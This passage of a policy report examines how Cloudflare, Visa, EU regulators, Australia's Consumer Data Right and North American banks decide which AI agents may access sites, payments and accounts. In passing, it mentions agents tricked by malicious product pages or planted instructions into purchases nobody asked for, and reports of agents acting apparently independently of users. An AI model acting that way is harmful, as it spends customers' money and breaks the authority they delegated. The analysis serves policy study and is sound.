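2. For each request, the operator's software uses the private key to compute a signature over details such as the website's name and an expiry time, and attaches it.
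3. The website, or Cloudflare on its behalf, looks up the public key and checks that it matches the signature.

Only the holder of the private key can produce a matching signature, and the check fails if someone alters the signed details on the way. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare recommends that signatures expire after about a minute, but doesn't check the single-use numbers that would stop someone from resending a copied request within that minute.

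The website also needs to find the right public key. In October 2025 Cloudflare worked with Amazon's service for running agents to propose a format for registries of keys, PPC Land reported. Amazon's cloud business was helping agents identify themselves in the same week that Amazon's retail business gave Perplexity a deadline for identifying Comet.

Cloudflare separates verified bots from signed agents. A verified bot, such as a search engine's crawler, usually works for one company. A signed agent takes its directions from users, as Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains, and the service that hosts its browser signs its requests. The signature identifies that host, which may not be the company that made the agent, so a site that wants to complain about the agent may have to ask the host who made it.

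Operators apply to have a bot or agent listed through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard. The operator of a verified bot proves the bot's identity either with Web Bot Auth or by the internet addresses it uses. A January 2025 version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* also required more than 1,000 requests a day across several sites, a name that no other listed service used, and the consent of site owners, which could be implicit. The traffic minimum has a technical purpose, because Cloudflare samples its traffic and can't find a bot that hardly ever appears. But it hurts newcomers, because a new agent needs visits to get listed and some sites may block it until it is listed.

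Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* adds that Cloudflare removes operators whose traffic goes quiet and restores them when it returns, and calls the programme "quality control for paying customers, and gatekeeping in the broader web context". Cloudflare also removes services from its global allowlist for breaking the requirements. If Cloudflare rejects an application, the dashboard shows no reason, and the applicant has to ask support staff. Applicants who can't see which requirement they failed will find it hard to contest the decision.

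A listing proves little more than who operates the software. Cloudflare acknowledges that a site may trust an operator without trusting all its users, and is experimenting with passing on information about the user. During the application, Cloudflare does not test whether an agent stays within a $20 limit or copies a customer's orders. It can notice bad conduct later if it leaves traces in web traffic, but not if it happens on the maker's servers.

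Signing works best for agents that run in a data centre, where the private key can stay secret. A key inside a browser on millions of laptops would soon leak, and requests would come from users' home IP addresses. The maker could have its own servers sign each request instead, though this would add traffic. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet favours agents that run in the user's own browser, but these are the hardest to identify with Cloudflare's methods.

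Cloudflare gains less than Amazon by refusing a shopping agent, since it doesn't run a shop. An operator it removes may also buy its other services, which gives Cloudflare a reason to be lenient. Cloudflare's power comes from the number of sites that rely on its judgment. Each site can make its own exceptions, but a small shop that has never heard of an agent will probably keep the default.

### Visa's registry of shopping agents

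Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol on 14 October 2025, after what it called a 4,700% surge in AI-driven traffic to US retail sites (Visa, 2025). Shops had spent years learning to block automated visitors and now had to distinguish those acting for customers from the rest. Visa's *From bot to buyer* argues that merchants need a common standard, because more than 175 million merchant locations can't build a separate connection to every AI company.

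The agent's maker first applies to Visa. According to Finextra, Visa vets the agent in a programme called Intelligent Commerce and then gives it its own key. When the agent visits a shop, it signs a message. According to VentureBeat, this message contains a statement that the agent is trusted and wants to look at products or buy something, along with information on whether the customer already has an account with the shop. It can also include information that helps with payment. The shop, or the company that handles its web traffic, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. The protocol, which Cloudflare helped to develop, uses the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth.

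If the check succeeds, the shop knows that Visa approved the agent and what the agent is there to do. But an agent fooled by a malicious product page would still hold a valid key and could sign a message about a purchase the customer never asked for. Visa's vetting may reduce that risk, but the signature shows only that the agent passed the vetting.

Visa runs both the vetting and the registry, so a maker who objects to a decision must first take the objection to Visa. Once Visa withdraws an agent's key, the agent fails the check at every shop that relies on the registry. Approval doesn't bind the shops, so Amazon could still turn away an agent that Visa has approved.

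Visa earns money when people pay by card, so it has good reason to admit any honest agent that brings purchases. But it also has a motive to reject agents that might steer their users towards bank transfers or another card network, because it would lose the fee. Visa's first specifications apply only to its own network, as Fintech News Singapore reported, although the company was also working with standards bodies on a more open approach.

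Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, supports purchases by agents in travel, retail and financial planning. Mastercard has also contributed a framework called Verifiable Intent to the work on common standards. It deals with proof of what the customer authorised, which a registry of approved agents can't provide. If Visa and Mastercard kept entirely separate lists, an agent's maker would face two reviews and a shop would have to check two registries.

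The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, wants to avoid such a patchwork. Its head, Andrew Shikiar, sets out three requirements in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Every agent needs cryptographic proof of what it is and who deployed it. Every transaction needs limits set by the person the agent acts for. Every action must be traceable to a real person who can withdraw the authority at any time. These requirements cover identification and delegation but do not include a test of how the agent behaves.

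Shikiar argues that no single company should vouch for every agent's transactions. By September 2026, FIDO, Visa, Mastercard and EMVCo, which maintains the chip-card standard, were all working on identity and payment frameworks (McConvey, 2026, *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*). An open standard would let any bank or shop check any agent's proof in the same way. Someone would still have to decide which agents to approve, as the card networks currently do for their own schemes.

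The history of payment cards shows that networks can enforce a standard but may be slow to do so. Shikiar recalls that US card fraud had passed $16 billion by 2014, while Americans were still using magnetic stripes. The industry moved to chips only then, years after other countries.

### What platforms know about abuse

The best argument for letting platforms do the checking is that they see attacks no outside laboratory can reproduce. Workspace's interfaces handle more than 2.8 trillion calls a month, according to TrustList. Google can compare an agent's behaviour with that of millions of other programs and notice when one login suddenly starts copying whole mailboxes. Its documentation on usage tiers lists API abuse and unintended mass data transfers as reasons for the new limits. A tester with 20 mock inboxes might never encounter either problem.

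Cloudflare has a similar advantage because it can see the same pattern of requests on many sites at once. This lets it identify a disguised crawler that a single shop, seeing only a few odd requests, couldn't distinguish from ordinary visitors. According to notes on sysdesign-wiki, the evidence Cloudflare published in August 2025 for a removal from its verified list came from a controlled experiment and an analysis of traffic across its customers' sites.

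Platforms can also act on what they learn faster than anyone else. Google manages the new Workspace tools itself, and it notes that agents that look up the available actions while they work get improvements automatically. If agents began to share confidential files by mistake, Google could add a confirmation step for all of them at once. A certifier would have to revise its standard and retest the agents, and even then could only establish that an agent normally asks before sharing.

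But a platform can observe only what agents do on it. Google can see an agent download a message but not how long the agent's maker keeps it, so Google's review sends developers to outside laboratories, and the 30-day limit will be hard to enforce without some form of audit. The platform also learns nothing from an agent's failures on other sites. Several organisations now offer independent tests of agents' conduct that can cover more than one platform, but these tests will miss the most important attacks if platforms don't share their incident data.

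Platforms have a legitimate reason to keep some warning signs secret, because attackers could use a published list to avoid detection. Platforms could share the list confidentially with a certifier and keep the power to suspend an agent as soon as an attack begins. Google could do both without deciding whether a competitor to Gemini may send email.

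## Apple, Google and WhatsApp in the EU: regulators review a platform's refusal

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can overrule a large platform that keeps other companies' products out. It has done this for accessories that connect to iPhones, AI assistants on Android phones and chatbots on WhatsApp. In each case it decided what access the platform had to give, without testing the other companies' products.

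### Equal access, with one exception

The Apple and Android cases rest on Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The act applies to "gatekeepers", large companies whose services many businesses need in order to reach consumers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper that controls an operating system must let other companies use the same functions as its own products, free of charge. For example, according to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025), only an Apple Watch could show iPhone notifications with images and let the wearer reply to them, so Apple has to open those functions to other makers' watches.

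The article's one exception lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to stop outside access from compromising the integrity of the system. This test is close to the one that Pattison and colleagues propose for platforms in general, but it is already law and puts the burden of proof on the platform. It also applies to fewer platforms. Amazon's shop and United's booking site are not operating systems, so Article 6(7) does not help an agent that they turn away.

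Because the wording is general, the Commission can hold "specification proceedings" to spell out what a company must do. It should send the company its preliminary findings within three months and decide within six. The decision is binding but carries no fine, because the Commission needs a separate investigation to establish whether the company broke the law.

### How Apple must handle a request

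Apple used to have sole control over whether to open a function to an outside developer. Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog describes how Apple could find that a request fell outside Article 6(7), or draw up a plan and then reject the request as unfeasible. The Commission opened two proceedings on 19 September 2024 and decided both on 19 March 2025. One decision covers nine functions for connected devices such as watches and headphones. The other lays down how Apple must treat requests, with the deadlines given in the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*:

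| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Apple decides whether the request is eligible | 20 working days |
| Apple sends a project plan | 40 working days |
| Apple develops the solution | 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on complexity |
| Apple releases it | 24 months in total at most |
| The developer contests a rejection | 15 working days |
| Apple's internal review board decides | 30 working days |
| An outside expert conciliates | 3 months |

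Apple must tell a rejected developer which criteria the request failed and send its justification to the Commission. It must also publish yearly figures on requests, processing times and disputes. Apple's product teams may not see the confidential information in a request. A certifier of agents would need a similar rule, since an application for certification can reveal what a competitor plans to release.

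Apple can still reject a request that falls outside Article 6(7), or restrict access to protect the system's integrity. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission read the integrity ground narrowly in its decision on connected devices. Apple may not choose which companies or uses benefit. It also may not refuse a company merely because it distrusts that company, since nobody outside Apple can verify trust. The Commission noted that EU lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restrictions but chose integrity alone.

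The right to contest a rejection is useful but slow. If both sides use every deadline, a developer whose request fails at the first step waits about three months for the review board's answer and up to three more for the conciliator's. Apple maintains the pool of conciliators and is bound by a conciliator's recommendation only if it agrees to it. Apple pays the costs for small and medium-sized companies. Developers still get more recourse here than in Google's review of Gmail apps. A US draft law on agents also provides for an appeal.

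*DMA* (2025), from the free-software campaigners at FSFE, criticises the long deadlines and the weak duties to document the interfaces. For AI agents, 24 months is a very long time. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity went from the first warning to an appeal ruling and an amended complaint in less time than that.

### Rival assistants on Android

The European Commission opened the Android proceedings on 27 January 2026, published draft measures on 27 April and adopted the final ones on 16 July, according to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The complaint was that Gemini could do things on a phone that other assistants could not.

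The decision covers 11 functions, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts into four groups. Some let a user start an assistant, for instance by voice. Others let the assistant see her data and surroundings, act in her apps, or use the phone's processing power. With screen automation, for example, an assistant can read her shopping list, open a supermarket's app in a hidden window and order each item while she does something else. Google must open these functions by 1 August 2027, but it has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. It may not charge for access, and it must share later improvements as soon as Gemini can use them.

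This brings the order close to the example of the shopping agent and the coffee. But the order binds only Google, so the supermarket could still forbid agents in its terms, as Amazon does.

Google may restrict five of the functions to assistants that hold a certificate. These are screen automation, direct actions inside apps, control of system settings, central access to the data that apps store on the phone, and suggestions based on what the user is doing. Google must publish draft terms for the scheme by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May. From then on it must accept applications, and each assessment may take at most four weeks. Google may set conditions on privacy, security and integrity, but not commercial conditions.

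The Commission overruled Google on who deserves access, but then gave Google back part of that decision. According to the Commission, independent third parties will certify assistants "along with Google". *Keeping the Gate* describes a less independent arrangement, in which Google certifies assistants itself or approves the bodies that do. Google can also revoke a certificate, and it appoints the body that hears appeals. Google would therefore be involved at every stage, even though it competes with the applicants.

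The criteria also give Google a lot of discretion. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". As Wolters Kluwer points out, the Commission can check whether an interface works by calling it, but it has no such simple way to check whether an assistant meets this requirement. Without a numerical threshold, a rejected applicant would have little basis for an appeal. The consultation in February 2027 is the best chance to add one. The terms could state how many planted instructions an assistant may obey in a fixed set of trials, and Gemini could take the same test.

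Google may also suspend a certified assistant temporarily if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that can cause serious and immediate harm. *Keeping the Gate* objects that the decision does not specify how strong this evidence must be, and that Android's automated abuse detection has wrongly flagged apps before. Some such power seems necessary, because an assistant that controls other apps can do a lot of damage in the weeks a hearing takes. The remedy for misuse is to have someone Google did not appoint review the suspension soon after it happens.

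This is hard to reconcile with the Apple decision, which ruled out trust as a ground for restrictions and did not accept security as a separate one. *Keeping the Gate* considers two explanations. The Commission may believe that Google will screen rivals without creating new obstacles, or it may regard agents as riskier than headphones. The paper prefers the second explanation, which is much more plausible because a misbehaving agent, unlike a headset, can place an order in its owner's name.

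### The security objection

Google has appealed against the order. Its senior director for competition, Oliver Bethell, said it would "weaken vital security protections on Android", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. In the consultation on the draft, Apple (2026) similarly warned that voice activation could record people by accident, that access to data and apps would endanger privacy and security, and that the measures conflicted with EU cybersecurity rules. Apple has an interest in opposing the measures because the Commission could later demand the same of the iPhone.

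*European Commission* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, goes further. It predicts that assistants could send data from the phone to their makers' servers, use it to target advertising and drain the battery. It also claims that Google may apply no checks. That claim is wrong for the five functions that require a certificate. It is closer to the truth for the other six, which include two of the post's main concerns: continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen, and the right to run in the background.

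The European Commission replies that users must consent before an assistant gets any of the functions, that the EU's data protection and cybersecurity laws still apply, and that Google may take measures strictly necessary for integrity. This answers part of the objection, but a user's consent does not cover other people in the room whom the microphone may record. Data protection law protects them mostly by punishing a company after it has misused a recording. It is hard to see why an assistant should need a certificate to read the data that apps store on a phone but not to receive a live feed from the phone's microphone.

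The objection also concerns expertise, because a competition authority may not know whether a restriction is the mildest one that works. In its response to a review of the DMA, Apple (2025) asked the EU to repeal the act or, failing that, to hand enforcement to an independent agency that would have to involve the EU's data protection and cybersecurity bodies. The request for repeal is plainly self-interested, but involving those bodies is still a good idea. The Commission did something similar in its decision on Google's search data, issued on the same day as the Android order, when it worked with outside privacy experts to determine how Google should anonymise the data.

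Commentators disagree about whether the order will do much good. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, called the draft "substantive and well-targeted" and predicted that it would curb Google's advantage. It assessed the draft before the Commission added the certificates. Daring Fireball says that most likely no major assistant will use the new functions, because they would exist only on Android in the EU. It points out that nobody has used the interfaces Apple built under the DMA for rival browser engines.

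### WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots

The WhatsApp case rests on ordinary competition law, which forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. On 15 October 2025, Meta banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to message customers on WhatsApp. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp. The banned assistants needed less access than a shopping agent does, because users messaged them as they would any business.

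The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes how the Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta its objections in February. On 4 March, Meta readmitted its rivals for a fee, which the Commission considered as bad as the ban. Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta then offered a free month in May. On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. Italy's competition authority had already ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban while it investigated.

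The Commission's order is an interim measure, which it can impose before proving its case. It needs to show that the company appears "at first sight" to have broken competition law and that waiting risks serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission last used this power before that in 2019. If Meta disobeys, it faces fines of up to 10% of its yearly turnover, plus daily penalties.

Meta said it would appeal. It called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other huge companies would get for free what European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta had also argued that technical pressures justified the exclusion. The Commission rejected that argument, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, which draws on the full text of the decision.

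As the Commission describes it, the order does not make access depend on how a chatbot behaves, so a chatbot that handles users' messages carelessly regains access on the same terms as a careful one. That may be tolerable for a chatbot that sees only what people write to it. For an agent that can read a whole inbox or spend money, a regulator would need evidence about the agent's conduct, which competition proceedings do not produce.

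### How long it took

| Case | Opened | Decision | Platform must comply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's request procedure | 19 September 2024 | 19 March 2025 | 20 May 2025; dispute resolution by 21 July 2025 |
| Assistants on Android | 27 January 2026 | 16 July 2026 | 1 August 2027; one function by August 2028 |
| Chatbots on WhatsApp | December 2025 | 9 June 2026 (interim) | Five working days after the order |

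Each decision took about six months, which is fast by the standards of competition law. By contrast, Google's case over a €4.1 billion Android fine lasted eight years, ending in July 2026 when the EU's highest court dismissed the company's last appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine*).

The slow part now comes after the decision. Android users will wait about a year for most of the new functions because Google has to build and test them. WhatsApp's rivals could return within days because Meta only had to undo a change. Commissioner Teresa Ribera stressed in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the order required no new engineering, only a return to what Meta had done until January. The Commission's legal argument also relied on the interface having been open to outside companies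 before. Such an order would be harder to get for an agent that a shop has never admitted.

Court review takes even longer. Google filed its challenge at the EU's General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. A challenge there does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders a suspension, so Google has to keep preparing for August 2027. The interim order on WhatsApp lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. The investigation has no deadline.

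## Bank accounts: public accreditation in Australia, bans in North America

The European Commission orders platforms to open up but doesn't vet the companies that come in, while Australia does both. Since July 2020, a law called the Consumer Data Right (CDR) has let Australian bank customers make their bank share their data with another company, but only if a public authority has approved that company. The scheme has since spread to energy suppliers and non-bank lenders. It shows government certification working in practice, although it approves companies rather than individual pieces of software. In the US and Canada, banks decide for themselves whether to admit third-party agents, and in October 2026 several of the largest shut them out.

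### What the Australian authority checks

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) approves the companies. Australia calls this accreditation, though elsewhere the word usually means approving a testing body. The ACCC's *Accreditation guidelines* (2024) list four criteria, and a company that meets them then takes a technical test.

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fit and proper person | Signed declarations from everyone who influences how the firm handles the data. The ACCC looks for serious convictions in the past 10 years, privacy breaches, insolvency and bans on directors |
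| Information security | A report by an independent assessor |
| Dispute resolution | An internal complaints procedure and membership of an outside complaints scheme |
| Insurance | A signed statement explaining why the firm's cover is adequate. There is no fixed minimum |
| Technical conformance | A pass in the Conformance Test Suite, after accreditation |

The fitness test covers the people who decide what happens to the data. In the ACCC's worked example, a fictional firm's data security manager has to sign a declaration, but its software engineer does not, because she follows other people's directions. If the firm makes a mistake, the complaints scheme lets a customer take her complaint to an outside body, and the insurance should give the firm the money to compensate her. None of the platform reviews described so far requires insurance or a complaints scheme.

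Accreditation takes effect when the firm appears on a public register. The firm then goes through "on-boarding" (ACCC, *On-boarding in CDR*, 2022), which includes the conformance tests. The tests check whether its software exchanges data as the scheme's technical standards require. They don't check what the software does with the data afterwards.

The ACCC aims to check within one to two weeks that an application is complete. Assessment and decision then take about four months, if the firm answers questions promptly. Banks that want to receive data can use a shorter form, and an old official estimate in the CDR Support Portal's *Timing for accreditation* said their applications would take no more than four weeks. The ACCC charges no application fee, but the firm must pay for its insurance and the security report. FST Media reported that SISS, which passes bank data to other firms, complained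 of excessive "time" and "cost" after becoming one of the first 15 firms to be accredited.

A rejected firm can appeal to a tribunal, which can replace the ACCC's decision with its own. It can also go to the Federal Court, which rules only on whether the decision was lawful. The ACCC first refused a firm, the payments company iSignthis, in December 2022, when 37 firms held accreditation. According to the ACCC's *iSignthis refused Consumer Data Right accreditation*, the company had not shown that it could meet the security requirements, had supplied no evidence of its current insurance policies, and had not satisfied the ACCC that it was fit and proper. Because the ACCC published its reasons, other applicants could learn from them, whereas an operator rejected by Cloudflare has to ask support staff what went wrong.

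The ACCC can also restrict a firm it has approved to particular websites or software products, or forbid it to use a certain app. The ACCC's *Conditions on accreditation* lists conditions it imposed on two firms, Solar Analytics and Basiq, in May and June 2026. The ACCC must normally hear from a firm before suspending its accreditation, but in an urgent case it can do so without notice. The firm can challenge the suspension before the tribunal, whereas on Android, Google will appoint the body that hears such appeals.

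### Banks have to serve an accredited firm

Accreditation limits the bank's right to refuse requests for data. Once the customer consents, the bank must answer a valid request from an accredited firm, with a few exceptions. An official answer in the CDR Support Portal's *2026 Implementation Call Q&A* (2026) suggests that a company holding data should never block an accredited firm by its IP address.

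The ACCC enforces this duty. National Australia Bank paid A$751,200 in penalties over alleged problems with its data quality, and Commonwealth Bank paid A$792,000 in a separate case, according to FX News Group's *CBA pays $792k in penalties for alleged breaches of Consumer Data Right*. Commonwealth Bank also promised to enable sharing for some business accounts it had left out. A bank can thus obstruct access without refusing it, by sending faulty data or omitting some accounts. The ACCC publishes a list of known gaps in banks' systems so that accredited firms can tell whether a fault is theirs or the bank's, according to its *About the schedule*.

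Under the rules in Consumer Data Right's *Legal obligations of data recipients*, the firm must give the customer its name and accreditation number, and let her choose which types of data to share and for how long. It may collect only the data it needs for the service, and she never has to reveal her password.

However, firms can still avoid these requirements through screen scraping, in which a customer gives a company her login details and its software logs in as her and copies what appears on the screen. Treasury's *Screen scraping* says an official review of the CDR recommended banning the practice wherever the CDR is a viable alternative. The government has put off a decision and given Treasury 12 more months to advise, according to InnovationAus' *Consumer data right 'reset' to reduce compliance costs, lift uptake*. At an event in May 2026, the ACCC's Ian Oppermann conceded that screen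 scraping "can still be easier" than following the CDR rules, as Harrison (2026) reports in *Australia opens the next chapter of consumer data rights*. Scott Farrell, who designed the scheme, warned at the same event about combining screen scraping with AI. An agent that drives a browser with the customer's password can do what a screen scraper does, so its maker has little reason to spend months on accreditation while screen scraping is still allowed.

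### Lighter routes for small firms

Only six firms had accreditation by November 2020, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Approaching CDR accreditation* (2020). The *Statutory Review of the Consumer Data Right* (2022) counted 32 in July 2022, of which 20 were active. By then the ACCC had opened cheaper routes for firms that couldn't meet the full requirements or didn't need full access.

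A sponsored firm needs an accredited company as its sponsor. The firm must meet the same criteria but may assess its own security instead of paying for an outside report, and it can't collect data directly from a bank. The sponsor must train the firm and take reasonable steps to make sure it follows the rules. If the firm goes 120 days without a sponsor, it loses its accreditation.

A representative needs no accreditation. It offers services under a contract with one accredited company, which collects the data for it. The accredited company is fully liable for how the representative uses the data, so it has a strong reason to choose its representatives carefully. A small agent maker could similarly enter the market quickly under a larger company that is liable for its mistakes. But it would depend on that company, which might be reluctant to help a competitor.

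Customers were slow to use the scheme too. Accenture's *Consumer Data Right Strategic Review* (2024), a report for the banks' lobby, found that 0.31% of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023. Banks bear much of the cost and have an interest in showing that few people benefit, but Heidi Richards, who reviewed compliance costs for the government, also found low uptake. She concluded that the process for writing the technical standards "lacked a commercial focus, transparency and industry collaboration" and led to impractical changes and unnecessary costs. She also found that the scheme made companies share data of limited value. Jones, in *Assistant Treasurer Stephen Jones speech to CEDA*, summed up her findings as "High costs – low uptake".

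The government announced a "reset" in August 2024, and use has since grown quickly. In July 2026 the ACCC counted more than 1.3 million users (roughly one Australian in twenty), about 135% more than a year earlier, according to Cyber Daily.

### An agent may read but not pay

The maker of an AI agent can apply for accreditation like any other firm. If it is accredited, its agent could read customers' balances and transactions with their consent. The accreditation criteria don't cover how an AI model behaves, so the ACCC would not find out whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in a document. The agent also couldn't pay a bill, because the CDR still covers only data sharing.

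Parliament passed a law in August 2024 that would let accredited firms start actions for customers, such as making payments or switching accounts. A minister first has to choose the actions, and regulators then have to write the rules. According to Harrison, the minister had not chosen any by May 2026. Tchetchenian (2026), in *MFAA presses Treasury to bring ATO data into CDR*, reports that in November mortgage brokers wanted a different extension that would let customers share their tax records, which would again give firms more data to read.

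Richards (2026), in *CDR Action Initiation and the Complexity Curse*, traces the delay to a flaw in the law's design. The law splits every action into two parts. The CDR governs the instruction that a firm sends to the bank, and existing financial law governs what the bank then does. Richards argues that financial law doesn't stop at that line, as the opening of a bank account illustrates:

- A firm that arranges a financial product for someone generally needs a financial services licence, even if it only passes on her instruction.
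- The bank must define which customers the product suits, and the companies that distribute it must report to the bank.
- The bank may rely on another firm's identity check only if the two have a written agreement and the bank keeps reviewing the firm's procedures.

But the CDR is meant to work without contracts between banks and accredited firms, so a bank would have to repeat the identity check outside the CDR process, which removes much of the convenience. Payments are another problem, because an existing code makes banks bear the loss from some unauthorised payments, while the new law protects a company from liability if it follows the CDR rules. Richards finds it unclear which would prevail.

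Two official trials support her account. In one, energy companies concluded that they wouldn't act on a customer's consent to switch plans unless the law protected them from compliance risks. In the other, a mortgage trial, participants expected compliance to cost more than the technology.

Richards sees three ways to resolve the conflict. The government could exempt CDR actions from some financial laws, copy the necessary protections into the CDR rules, or let banks refuse actions when the laws conflict. She thinks the last option would defeat the purpose of the scheme, since banks could then turn away the firms that compete with them. The second option has worked in Brazil, where the central bank oversees both open banking and consumer credit, and so could write the consumer protections into the open-banking rule.

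New Zealand shows that public accreditation can cover payments. Its largest banks have had to serve accredited firms since December 2025, and customers can authorise those firms to make payments on their behalf. *Uptake of Consumer Data Right* (2026), from the business ministry MBIE, reports 17 accredited firms at the end of October 2026. That month they made more than 666,000 payment requests worth over NZ$184 million, although one bank's figures may include a few firms without accreditation. This suggests that Australia could have started with payments. It doesn't refute Richards's point about harder cases, because a payment is simpler than a mortgage application.

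### Why North American banks shut agents out

The North American bans followed the launch of Meta's Muse in September 2026. Within weeks, several banks said publicly that they would not allow agents like it.

| Bank | Restriction | Approved route |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No outside agents in client accounts until its own protective tools are ready | None announced |
| Citigroup | No agent may log in or carry out transactions | Read-only access through certain open-banking providers |
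| Bank of America | Limits on agents' access to deposits until it is clear who is liable | In talks with agent makers |
| RBC | No direct access to online banking or other services behind a login | None announced |
| BMO | No access to its digital services and no transactions | None announced |

The details on US banks come from *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), and those on Canadian banks from *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Morgan Stanley and Charles Schwab also block agents. Like United's ban on ticket purchases, these restrictions don't depend on how safe an agent is.

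The banks' most persuasive reason is that customers have been giving agents their passwords. An agent with a password can do whatever the customer can, including things she never asked for. JPMorgan's finance chief also objects to agents that navigate by reading the screen, the method Australia has been trying to replace. In Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), a person in the industry says a transaction can't count as unauthorised if the customer shared her credentials. She could then lose money to an agent's mistake and have no claim on the bank.

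It is much less clear how often this happens. The news site Axios reported that some agents had tried to take actions apparently independent of their users' instructions. But a person familiar with Morgan Stanley said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, and Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said his firm had to block "not many". He added that Schwab wants control over "authentication and the experience". Authentication is a security matter, but Amazon also wants control over the experience.

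Bank of America mainly wants to establish who pays when an AI agent authorises a payment that goes wrong, and it believes a human should approve any money leaving an account. It also worries that customers won't be able to trace funds an agent has moved. These are reasonable conditions. The standard Zhang and Xu propose already covers confirmation and logs, and it could also require insurance, as Australia does. A law or a contract would still have to settle how the bank, the agent's maker and the customer divide the loss.

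Banks also stand to lose a lot of money. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an agent could move a customer's idle cash into an account that pays 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. According to the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, whose report Albu summarises, paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. He also argues that banks lend out of these deposits, so a rapid outflow could affect the whole financial system. If so, financial regulators should deal with it, since customers are entitled to move their savings by hand.

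Under the test Pattison and colleagues propose, a bank could justify banning agents that use a customer's password, because the risk is concrete and safer connections exist. A ban on every transaction by every agent is harder to justify, because the bank could instead issue a revocable token, cap the amount and ask the customer to confirm in the bank's own app. The restrictions at Bank of America and JPMorgan are somewhat easier to defend, because both banks have said what would end them. Citigroup's read-only route is useful for budgeting but doesn't let an agent pay a customer's bills.

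### Open-banking law in the US and Canada

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, entitles consumers to their own financial data but creates no public accreditor. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have made banks share those data free of charge with companies that had obtained the customer's consent and promised to obey the rule's limits on using the data. The ACCC examines companies before they get access, but nobody would have done so under the US rule, although a bank could have refused access on security grounds.

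The rule has had little effect so far. Banks sued, the bureau reopened the rule in August 2025, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing it until the reconsideration was finished. News reports on the bans a year later mention no replacement. According to Albu, regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and officials believe the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises an autonomous system and who is liable for its errors. The original rule covered access to data and did not require banks to let agents make transfers. A draft law for a federal registry of agents would go further.

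Canada has chosen a model closer to Australia's, with a public body accrediting firms. It passed a framework law in June 2024, and the federal budget of November 2025 proposed putting the Bank of Canada in charge of the scheme, with data sharing first and payments and account switching planned for mid-2027. Even on that timetable, no accredited firm could have used the scheme to move a customer's money in October 2026. RBC and BMO said their bans were meant to keep clients safe, and BNN Bloomberg does not report either bank mentioning the scheme.

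### Is public certification slow and shallow?

Critics of public certification expect it to be slow and technically shallow. Australia's record partly supports both criticisms, but the delays have different causes and would need different remedies.

Conflicts between laws have caused the longest delay. Payments under the CDR have been waiting since August 2024. Faster work by the ACCC would not have helped, because there was nothing yet to apply for. A private certifier would face the same obstacle. It could test a payment agent in a week, but its certificate wouldn't settle whether the agent's maker needs a financial licence or who bears the loss from fraud.

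The technical standard has also taken time and money, though it is hard to say how much. Banks and accredited firms must rebuild their systems when it changes, and Richards found that the people who wrote it had paid too little attention to implementation. The Data Standards Body (2026), which writes the standard, proposed publishing changes on a planned schedule with uniform start dates. The problem is likely to be worse for AI agents because their capabilities change faster than the format of a bank statement.

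There is little evidence that a shortage of staff held up accreditation. In FST Media's *No backlog in open banking accreditation process says CDR operations chief*, an ACCC official said that complete applications didn't take very long to assess. At least 39 firms had started an application without submitting it, and others still had to fix security problems that the ACCC's audits had found. The official had an interest in denying a backlog, and SISS's complaint is evidence against the claim. But making firms fix security flaws is part of the purpose of certification, even if it delays them. Staffing could matter more once the scheme covers actions, since Richards expects that each regulator involved may need a new team.

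Four months would still be too long if an agent's maker had to repeat the process for every new model. Australia avoids this by accrediting the firm, which can then update its software and must report only material changes that might affect its compliance. This saves time but makes scrutiny less thorough, because an agent could behave quite differently after an update and the ACCC might not find out until something went wrong.

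The Australian checks are shallow only in that they don't test how a firm's software behaves. The refusal of iSignthis suggests that the ACCC takes security seriously, and independent assessors supply expertise that a competition authority may lack. The government could close the gap in the standard by requiring a second outside report, on whether the agent stays within its instructions and resists planted instructions. The applicant would probably hire and pay the assessor for that report, as it does for the security report, and an assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

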